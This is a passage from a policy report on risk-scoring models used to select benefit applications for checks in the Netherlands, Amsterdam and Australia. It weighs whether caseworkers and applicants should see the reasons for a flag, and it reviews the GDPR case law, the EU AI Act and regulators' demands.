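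The same indicator can mean something quite different when the agency uses it for another purpose. Toeslagen built a separate model to predict who would have trouble paying within half a year. In a letter of February 2022, the Ministerie van Financiën listed its eight indicators, which included the number of children in care, outstanding benefit debts and the parent's own contribution. The risk-classification model had also used all three. But the people with the highest scores in the separate model received an offer of personal help, which they could refuse, and no extra checks. "Large outstanding debt" is much less threatening as a reason for an offer of help than as a reason for a check. El Aazani and colleagues similarly allowed more room for profiling when a re-examination really served to help people, though they warned that friendlier letters alone would not give it that purpose.

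### Showing the reasons or reviewing blind

The main argument for showing caseworkers the reason for a flag is that an undirected check can burden the parent. If the official doesn't know what to look for, the parent may have to prove everything. An official who knows the reason can also stop once it is resolved, for example when an employer confirms the mother's hours. And a caseworker who repeatedly sees "recent citizen service number" as the reason can report the pattern to a manager.

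However, a reason may focus the official's attention on one suspicion. A caseworker told to look at the hours might read an ordinary gap in the timesheets as confirmation and miss that the agency has recorded the wrong hourly rate and is paying the mother too little.

A caseworker might also count the same fact twice. Suppose the score implies a 30 percent chance that the application is incorrect, and the long distance to the centre has already doubled the odds in that calculation. If the caseworker treats the distance as further evidence and doubles the odds again, their estimate rises to about 46 percent without any new information.

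The Dutch parliament adopted a motion by the member Van Nispen calling for "blind" assessment of citizens where possible. In *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, an annex to a 2026 letter to parliament, the interior ministry (BZK) agreed with researchers that further study is needed of how automated selection affects the way staff handle files and reach decisions. The ministry had also added a recommendation to do such research to its guidance for public bodies.

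Toeslagen's old procedure was not blind, however, because caseworkers saw the "high risk" label without the information that might have limited their suspicion. A blind review must also hide who was flagged. Rotterdam did this in its 2017 test by mixing high scorers with randomly chosen recipients. The drawback is that officials must then ask everyone the same broad set of questions, including people the computer picked for one small discrepancy.

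A reasonable compromise would be to tell the caseworker what to check, such as the parent's working hours, but not the parent's risk score. A second official could then decide on the benefit from the evidence alone, without knowing whether the model or a random draw selected the file. This would take more staff time, and the caseworker could still be biased in choosing what evidence to request.

### What Toeslagen learned from its successor model

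Toeslagen has tried the opposite of blind review in the risk-classification model's successor, which it first called the treatment-choice model. Caseworkers know why a file was selected and disclose the reason. They proposed the indicators from experience, and a selected file could lead to a phone call, a reminder letter or personal help as well as a correction.

Parliament had been told that the first pilot covered 500 applications. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Verzenden Kamerbrief IGB-Huur* (2025), a set of internal notes on the rent benefit version, corrects this to 150, which staff handled between April and December 2021. Caseworkers and applicants both liked knowing the reason for the selection, and applicants appreciated being able to discuss it by phone. But these conversations could make a review much longer, and because the agency now kept paying during reviews, applicants who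 turned out to be receiving too much had more to repay.

These results concern how people experienced the review, and the notes include no comparison with caseworkers who did not know the reason. A pilot of this size could hardly have measured a difference in accuracy. If knowing the reason raised the share of files that caseworkers decide correctly from 70 to 80 percent, the agency would need about 290 files in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. With 150 files split into two groups, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more.

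A good trial would also include some files with a misleading reason code. If caseworkers who read "check the hours" became better at finding wrong hours but overlooked a wrong address, the codes would have made them rely more on the model without necessarily making them more accurate. The agency would need independent experts to determine the right answer for each file, because it could not judge the caseworkers' accuracy by their own corrections.

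The second pilot tested the indicators instead. Staff handled 2,400 rent benefit applications, two thirds selected by the model and the rest drawn at random. Officials had considered assessing the files without changing anyone's benefit, to protect applicants in case the selection proved discriminatory. They decided to carry out the whole process, partly because it would be odd to ask people for documents and then do nothing with them. After an interim evaluation, Toeslagen postponed the definitive awards for all 2,400 applicants so that it could still undo corrections.

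For each of the nine indicators, the notes give a reason that a caseworker could understand.

| Indicator | Why it might matter | After the second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant owns the home | Owners have no right to rent benefit | Kept |
| Someone related to the applicant lives at the address but is missing from the household | That person's income may count | Kept |
| Rent differs greatly from the previous period | One of the two figures may be wrong | Still under analysis |
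| Rent differs greatly from the landlord's figure | The applicant's figure may be wrong | Still under analysis |
| Several attempts to enter the rent | The applicant may be unsure, or testing which amount pays most | Not kept |
| Rent at or just below the legal maximum | The applicant may have adjusted it, or mistaken the maximum for the amount to enter | Not kept |
| Rent briefly below the maximum, then above it | The applicant may have reported a low rent to secure a lasting right | Not kept |
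| Rent above the maximum, then below it | The new figure may be false, or the old one may have been a mistake | Not kept |
| Unusual service costs | Many tenants misunderstand what these are | Not kept |

Several of these descriptions include an innocent explanation as well as a suspicious one, which a credit reason code never does. That could reduce anchoring, because a caseworker who reads that a tenant may have been unsure about the rent is reminded to ask about it.

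Clear reasons did not guarantee a balanced selection. The model used no personal characteristics, but at the interim evaluation 24 percent of the people it had selected did not have Dutch nationality, compared with 14 percent of all rent benefit recipients. Young people, single people without children and applicants with a high rent for their income were also overrepresented. A caseworker reading "several attempts to enter the rent" beside one file could not have noticed these imbalances, which only appear when whole groups are compared. The Selectiviteitsscan, a tool that Dutch research and benefit bodies developed in 2025, makes such comparisons possible. According to the Ministerie van BZK, it links an agency's selections to national statistics on characteristics such as migration background without letting the agency see that sensitive data.

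By May 2025 the Ministerie van Financiën had reduced the model to the two indicators that had proved effective and, in its analysis, showed no disproportionate effect on any group. It dropped the other five either because the pilot could not establish that they worked or because changes to rent benefit from 2026 made them less relevant. Toeslagen planned to use the reduced model from June 2025 and to continue selecting files at random as well.

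The remaining criteria barely amount to a risk model, because the reasons for selecting a claim are nearly the same as the possible reasons for a decision on it. Owning the home rules out rent benefit, and a missing household member can change the amount. Dropping the statistical clues that made the old model hard to explain largely solves the problem of explaining a flag, but the new model will probably miss errors that can't be detected from such direct evidence.

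### What Amsterdam's Smart Check showed its reviewers

Amsterdam tried to keep the statistical clues and explain them. Its Smart Check model scored new welfare applications using 15 indicators, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", which learns a separate curve for each indicator and adds up the results, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of indicators. As with a scorecard, the reasons for a score can be read directly from the model.

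According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the pilot in the Algorithm Register, the tool showed which data had led to the label "worthy of investigation". One enforcement official checked whether the label was justified, another carried out the investigation, and an official from the income department made the decision. The city wrote instructions against trusting the model too much and trained staff to use its information. The entry does not specify whether the reviewers saw a ranked list of reasons, the full score or something else, or whether the official who made the decision saw it too.

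The pilot ran in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city had hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them. In internal tests, the model had been 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found, using results the city calculated for the journalists, that the model flagged more people in the pilot and that the share of flags that deserved an investigation hardly changed.

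According to a more favourable account on the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives (flags on applications that did not deserve one). The two accounts may use different measures. If 50 of the caseworkers' 100 flags are false positives and 62 of the model's 130 are, the share of false positives falls from 50 to 48 percent, but twelve more people face a needless investigation. That would fail the city's own aim of sparing people investigations.

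The comparison between the model and the caseworkers is also uncertain. The Pulitzer Center describes an official reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had replaced the caseworkers' first screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. According to the public register, officials check the model's label, which fits the Lighthouse Reports account better.

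Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a cut-off that was probably too low. More than half of the past cases used for training had deserved an investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The city could have raised the cut-off, but it had more trouble with bias.

| Selection | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers before the pilot | Dutch nationals and women |
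| First version of the model | Non-Dutch nationals and men |
| Version adjusted for nationality, on earlier applications | Nearly equal by nationality |
| The same version in the pilot | Dutch nationals and women |

In one test of the first version, the model wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 percent of Dutch ones. Yet a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong (39.6 percent against 33.3 percent), because the model flagged non-Dutch applicants much more often. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged. A reviewer could not have learned from the reasons listed beside an individual application which measure the city ought to use, or that the adjusted model had begun to err in the other direction.

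Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city had spent an estimated €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 on advice from Deloitte. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had opposed the project since March 2022, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The council also objected to variables such as year of birth, and to the city's use of algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. In response, the city removed potentially discriminatory variables. Showing reasons beside each file might have met part of the complaint about transparency, but not the other objections.

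The published results measure the model's selections, so they give little indication of whether the reasons helped the reviewers. Amsterdam's experience is therefore weak evidence against reason codes, but stronger evidence that a city can build a readable model, train its staff, consult widely and still have a poor basis for deciding whom to investigate.

A more modest Amsterdam tool comes closer to giving useful reason codes. It compares the answers of self-employed people who apply for assistance with other records. According to the Algorithm Register, it grants about 5 percent of applications automatically and gives caseworkers "points of attention" for further assessment. An official can resolve a mismatch between an answer and a record by asking the applicant, but there may be nothing to resolve when a flag rests on a statistical association with past errors.

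### Whether disclosure helps people evade detection

Governments have long resisted disclosure, arguing that fraudsters would learn to avoid the flags. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer during the 2017–18 session, the Dutch government said it could withhold an algorithm to protect its fraud detection methods, because the tool would otherwise lose its value. The State made a similar argument in the SyRI case.

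How far that is true depends on what the applicant could do with the information.

| Indicator | Can the applicant change it? | What a dishonest applicant gains by knowing it |
|---|---|---|
| Age, or age of the citizen service number | No | Nothing |
| Hours of childcare, distance to the centre | Only by changing her arrangements or lying about them | A reason to lie, though invoices and registers may expose it |
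| Rent in round figures, several attempts to enter it | Easily | A way to avoid the flag and keep the false claim |

Secrecy is partly justified for the indicator in the last row, because someone who invents a rent of €610 could enter €613 instead if they knew that round figures attract attention. Claimants can't change a citizen service number in the same way, so keeping that kind of indicator secret protects the agency from criticism more than from fraud.

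Toeslagen's recent practice also weakens the general claim. Before putting the rent benefit model into use, the Ministerie van Financiën told parliament in a public letter exactly which two criteria would lead to selection. It also released the internal notes on the other seven indicators, two of which it might still add. Homeowners gain little from knowing the first criterion if the agency can check ownership in other records. The second is easier to evade, because a couple could register at separate addresses. The ministry evidently accepted that risk, but it has not reported whether anyone's behaviour changed.

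The risk of gaming also depends on how much the agency discloses. A parent who is told that her hours of care prompted a question learns one reason after the fact, but not how many points it added or the cut-off score. An organised group could learn more by submitting many applications and comparing the codes, as the people behind the Bulgarian fraud might have done. An agency could limit this by withholding the few easily manipulated indicators from applicants while still showing them to caseworkers. Random checks would also help, since applicants cannot avoid them by changing their answers.

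Secrecy also has a drawback when most errors are honest. One service cost rule in the rent benefit pilot picked out tenants who reported more than €12 in energy costs and no other service costs, because they may have entered their own home's energy bill by mistake. A tenant who knows the rule can correct the form before anyone has to review it.

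## What the law now requires officials to know and to tell

Toeslagen could decide for itself whether to show caseworkers the criteria of its new rent benefit model and whether to publish them. The law could require flags to be explained to the officials who work from them, to the people flagged, or to both. European law is fairly detailed about what citizens may learn but much vaguer about what officials must know.

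### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR bans fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, except where a contract, consent or a law with suitable safeguards allows them. If an organisation makes such a decision, Article 15 entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An organisation might seem able to avoid both articles by having an employee sign every decision.

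In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. A woman in Germany had been refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low.

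The CJEU wanted to close a gap that would arise if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The credit agency would then not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not, because it did not have the information. Toeslagen's caseworkers were in much the same position as the bank, except that the analysts who had the scorecard also worked for Toeslagen. The GDPR places its duties on the organisation as a whole, so Toeslagen could not have refused a parent an explanation merely because her caseworker did not have one.

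How heavily an official relies on a score is a question of fact, as a 2023 Verfassungsblog commentary on the ruling notes. Toeslagen's caseworkers checked the file before acting, and they reduced or stopped 63 percent of the childcare benefits they reviewed after the model selected them, well short of almost all. The score therefore probably did not count as the decision to stop a benefit.

The agency delayed payment because the model had selected an application, before any caseworker had looked at it. For a first-time applicant, a month or more without the benefit could well be a significant effect. If so, the selection was itself an automated decision, even when the caseworker later found everything in order. The Hague court left a similar question open in the SyRI case.

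Robodebt would have been a simpler case under European law. When someone did not respond, the system could raise a debt from the averaged figure without an official assessing it, which would have counted as an automated decision even without the SCHUFA ruling.

The more seriously an official reviews a case, the less likely Article 22 is to apply, and the weaker the person's claim to an explanation of the score. Article 15 requires that explanation "at least" for decisions covered by Article 22, which leaves room for a wider duty but does not clearly impose one. A thorough review can therefore protect a mother from a wrong decision, but she may have no clear right to know why her case was reviewed.

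### What an explanation must contain

A little over a year later, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. The credit agency told her that it had given certain personal details "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

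An expert appointed by that court thought the agency should give her the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The CJEU set a different standard, under which the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The complexity of a model does not excuse the organisation from explaining it. The court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

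Explanations of that kind are easy to imagine for the four systems, though each has a difficulty. The personal details below are invented.

| System | Possible explanation | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-classification model | With 140 hours of childcare instead of 180, your application would not have been selected | It may be true only for that month, because the cut-off depended on the other applications and the available staff |
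| SyRI | One agency has you as single and another as married, and without that difference there would be no report | The legislation required confidentiality |
| Rotterdam's model | If you had passed the Dutch language requirement, your score would have been too low for selection | Someone has to run the model again, and the effect depends on your other details |
| Robodebt | If you earned the whole A$26,000 before January, you owe nothing | The department has to choose the change that matters |

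When an organisation explains a decision by naming a change that would have altered it, it still has to choose which change to name. Even a change that the applicant cannot make may be worth knowing about. A parent who learned that an older citizen service number would have kept her off the list could have asked what the number's age had to do with childcare.

The court also held that an organisation relying on trade secrets must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Dutch State did not do this with SyRI's model. Welfare agencies, however, usually justify secrecy by the need to catch fraud, not by trade secrets. The GDPR lets governments restrict the right of access by law if this is necessary and proportionate. According to *Principes voor profilering* (2026), a report by the temporary Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie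 en Racisme (state commission against discrimination and racism), Dutch public bodies that profile people often have a legal power to refuse access.

Neither ruling gives caseworkers a right to see the reasons for a selection. An agency that has to explain its scores on request must be able to produce those reasons, and could then easily add them to the file. But it could also have analysts answer each request separately, and a parent who doesn't know that a model selected her is unlikely to ask. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions covered by Article 22 without being asked, but this applies only if the selection counts as such a decision.

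### The AI Act's duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on the provider that develops a "high-risk" system and the deployer that uses it. A public body that builds and uses its own model, as Toeslagen did, is both provider and deployer.

| Article | Who must be informed | What they must know or be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The organisation using the system | Interpret the output and use it properly, with instructions that include, where applicable, information for explaining the output |
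| 14 | The people who oversee the system | Understand its limits, beware of relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly and be able to disregard it |
| 26 | The people who oversee the system | Have the necessary competence, training and authority |
| 26 | The people it is used on | Know that the organisation uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them or to help make them |
| 86 | A person adversely affected by a decision based on the output | Receive a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

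A caseworker who receives only a list of citizen service numbers cannot usefully interpret the system's output. If Article 14 applied to her, Toeslagen would have had difficulty defending that list. But the act lets the agency decide who oversees the system, and the agency could name the analysts, who already understood the scorecard. These articles do not expressly require the reasons for each selection to accompany the file.

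Under Article 86, a parent might not have learned much about why she was selected either. An agency could answer that a model had picked her file and that a caseworker had stopped the benefit because proof of the March payment was missing. That answer would describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision without naming any indicators. The agency might also argue that the article did not apply because the decision was based on the missing document, not the model's output. Still, a parent who received such an answer in 2014 would have known which document to send.

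### Whether fraud selection is high-risk

The high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the act include those that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. An agency could argue that a selection model does none of this, because it only determines which files an official opens. The opposing argument is that a model trained to recognise incorrect applications does evaluate eligibility, if only roughly, and that its selections lead to reductions and repayments.

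The act exempts some listed systems that only prepare an assessment, but never those that profile people. Predicting a parent's risk of error from her income, age and household is profiling, so an agency could not use this exemption. It would have to show that fraud selection falls outside the list. The list is more naturally read as covering a model like Toeslagen's, but the text does not mention selection for checks. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

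Some of the systems in this report would probably fall outside the act for another reason. The act covers systems that infer how to produce their output and generally excludes those that only follow rules written by people. Rotterdam's boosted trees are clearly covered, but Robodebt's arithmetic and the fixed criteria of Toeslagen's new rent benefit model probably are not. None of these duties may therefore apply to a simple calculation, even though it can harm hundreds of thousands of people.

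Organisations usually make the initial classification themselves. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit warned that this gives public bodies a reason to rate their risks as low, because fewer requirements then apply. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme reports that in March 2026 public bodies had labelled only 38 of the 1,392 algorithms in the national register (less than 3 percent) as high-risk. Many of the others do routine office work, so this does not by itself prove that public bodies are avoiding the label.

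An amendment to the act, in force since 27 July 2026, also postponed the rules for the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the new date covers systems for access to essential services. The right in Article 86 depends on the same list, so people can presumably make little use of it before December 2027. The act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to comply for systems already in use.

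### The Dutch regulator and the tax authority's selection tools

The GDPR already applies, and the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has used it to press the tax authority to examine its own selection tools. The regulator's letter of 8 August 2025, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, urgently requested a plan for testing all of them. The tax authority had reported more than 100 tools. For over half, the selection criteria rested on general experience or had no documented basis. The tax authority did not seem to check regularly for discrimination, and in some cases there was no human intervention or it did not know whether there was any.

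The demand concerns the tax authority, which no longer includes Toeslagen, but the regulator's four conditions are a useful test of the old childcare model.

| Condition | The risk-classification model |
|---|---|
| The organisation has examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination | It used nationality for years |
| It checks periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway | The age of the citizen service number escaped attention |
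| Selection has significant effects only after meaningful human intervention | Payments often stopped or stayed at the old amount before a caseworker looked |
| Selection does not automatically have other significant effects | Officials elsewhere used the scores, though not automatically |

The condition on human intervention would have come closest to showing caseworkers why the model selected a parent. An official can check a parent's entitlement without knowing this, but an official who has to approve a delay in her payment needs to know what the doubt is to judge whether it is serious enough to make the family wait. This reason for showing the indicators would have been much weaker if Toeslagen had kept paying during the review, as it does now.

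The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also wanted the tax authority to examine whether some selections need a specific law. The general Dutch exception for automated decisions by public bodies does not cover decisions based on profiling. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Beleidsreactie op brief “Verzoek tot het maken van een plan”* (2025), the state secretary for tax replied that such a law would not be a complete solution, since the tax authority would still have to meet the other requirements. He defended the tools with an example in which an official who saw the criterion would know what to check: taxpayers who deduct financing costs for their home for the first time and often make mistakes.

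The tax authority delivered its plan by the deadline of 1 December 2025. Under the plan, teams with legal, technical and ethical expertise will test every tool, starting with those riskiest for citizens and small businesses. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), dated 23 February, called the plan a "solid basis" but said success depended on carrying it out. The tax authority aims to finish testing the riskiest tools by 31 December 2026 and to correct any faults afterwards. The regulator has warned that delays could lead to heavier enforcement.

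### What the algorithm register leaves out

The Algorithm Register informs the general public. Registration is voluntary, but the tax authority promised to add all its high-impact algorithms by the end of 2025. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme considers the register incomplete. The commission cites the data protection authority's March 2026 finding that many municipal organisations had registered no algorithms and that many municipal entries concerned tasks such as processing email.

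Even a complete register would describe systems rather than individual cases. The Algorithm Register's entry on childcare benefit, *Calculate childcare allowance*, lists the data used to calculate the benefit for about 700,000 households. It says an official reviews an application manually if data are missing, if there is a technical error or as part of a check, but gives no criteria for selecting applications to check. A parent could learn from the entry which of her data count towards the amount, but neither she nor her caseworker could learn why her application was under review.

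### The call to stop profiling

In May 2026 the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme went further than the regulator and called on the government to stop its current data-driven profiling. It argued that profiling often leads to discrimination, that people can hardly defend themselves against profiling, and that often no evidence shows that it works better than the alternatives. It proposed checking people at random or checking everyone instead. The commission said that if the government continues profiling, it should have to show that its profiles do not discriminate.

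Random selection would largely solve the problem of officials being unable to explain why someone was flagged, because a caseworker could truthfully tell each person that they were chosen at random. It would also find about a third fewer errors, by Rotterdam's own figures. Random checks would therefore affect more people who had done nothing wrong, but would spread the burden evenly. Checking everyone by hand would have required more than a hundred times as many childcare reviews as Toeslagen carried out on cases its model selected.

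The commission's report also mentions proposals that would leave profiling in place but make it easier to challenge. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights proposed that formal decisions directly affecting citizens should include an explanation of how any profile or algorithm worked. Carolus Grütters proposed defining a "selection decision" in general administrative law and attaching safeguards to it. Being put on a selection list was not a decision Dutch parents could object to, a gap his proposal could address. To defend a selection against an objection, the agency would also have to record its reasons, which the caseworker could then consult.

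On 10 June, Beckerman (2026) proposed in parliament, in *Motie van het lid Beckerman*, that the government carry out the commission's recommendations on profiling. On 2 July, the interior minister wrote in the Ministerie van BZK's *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme juni 2026* (2026) that the government would respond to the profiling report together with the commission's final report, but he could not yet say when.

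Senators who met the former commission on 29 September mainly wanted to know what had happened to its recommendations (Eerste Kamer, *Gesprek over tegengaan discriminatie en racisme*, 2026). The minister's next letter began with the planning of the response (Ministerie van BZK, *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026*, 2026). The ministry is also working on a bill that would extend the general equal treatment act to government actions, and expects to have a draft ready for public consultation in the first half of 2027.

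### Australia after the Royal Commission

In its chapter on automated decisions and data matching, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. It said that people affected should have a clear way to seek a review, departments should explain on their websites in plain language how the process works, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. It also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use.

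The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a general framework in November 2024. A narrower duty takes effect on 10 December 2026, when Privacy Act amendments that parliament passed in 2024 will require organisations covered by the act, including federal agencies, to add information on automated decisions to their privacy policies. The duty covers decisions that could significantly affect people's rights or interests, including those where a computer program does something substantially and directly related to the decision. The policies must describe the kinds of decisions and the kinds of personal information the programs use.

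The student who received a debt of A$6,435 could have learned from a privacy policy that the department used tax data to calculate debts, but not that it had divided her A$26,000 by 26 fortnights. Publishing the business rules, as the Royal Commission recommended, would have let anyone who understood benefit law see that calculation.

Compliance officers needed evidence of fortnightly earnings and permission to ask employers for it. An auditing body with access to the department's files could have found that they lacked both, unless the department withheld documents from it, as it had from the Ombudsman.
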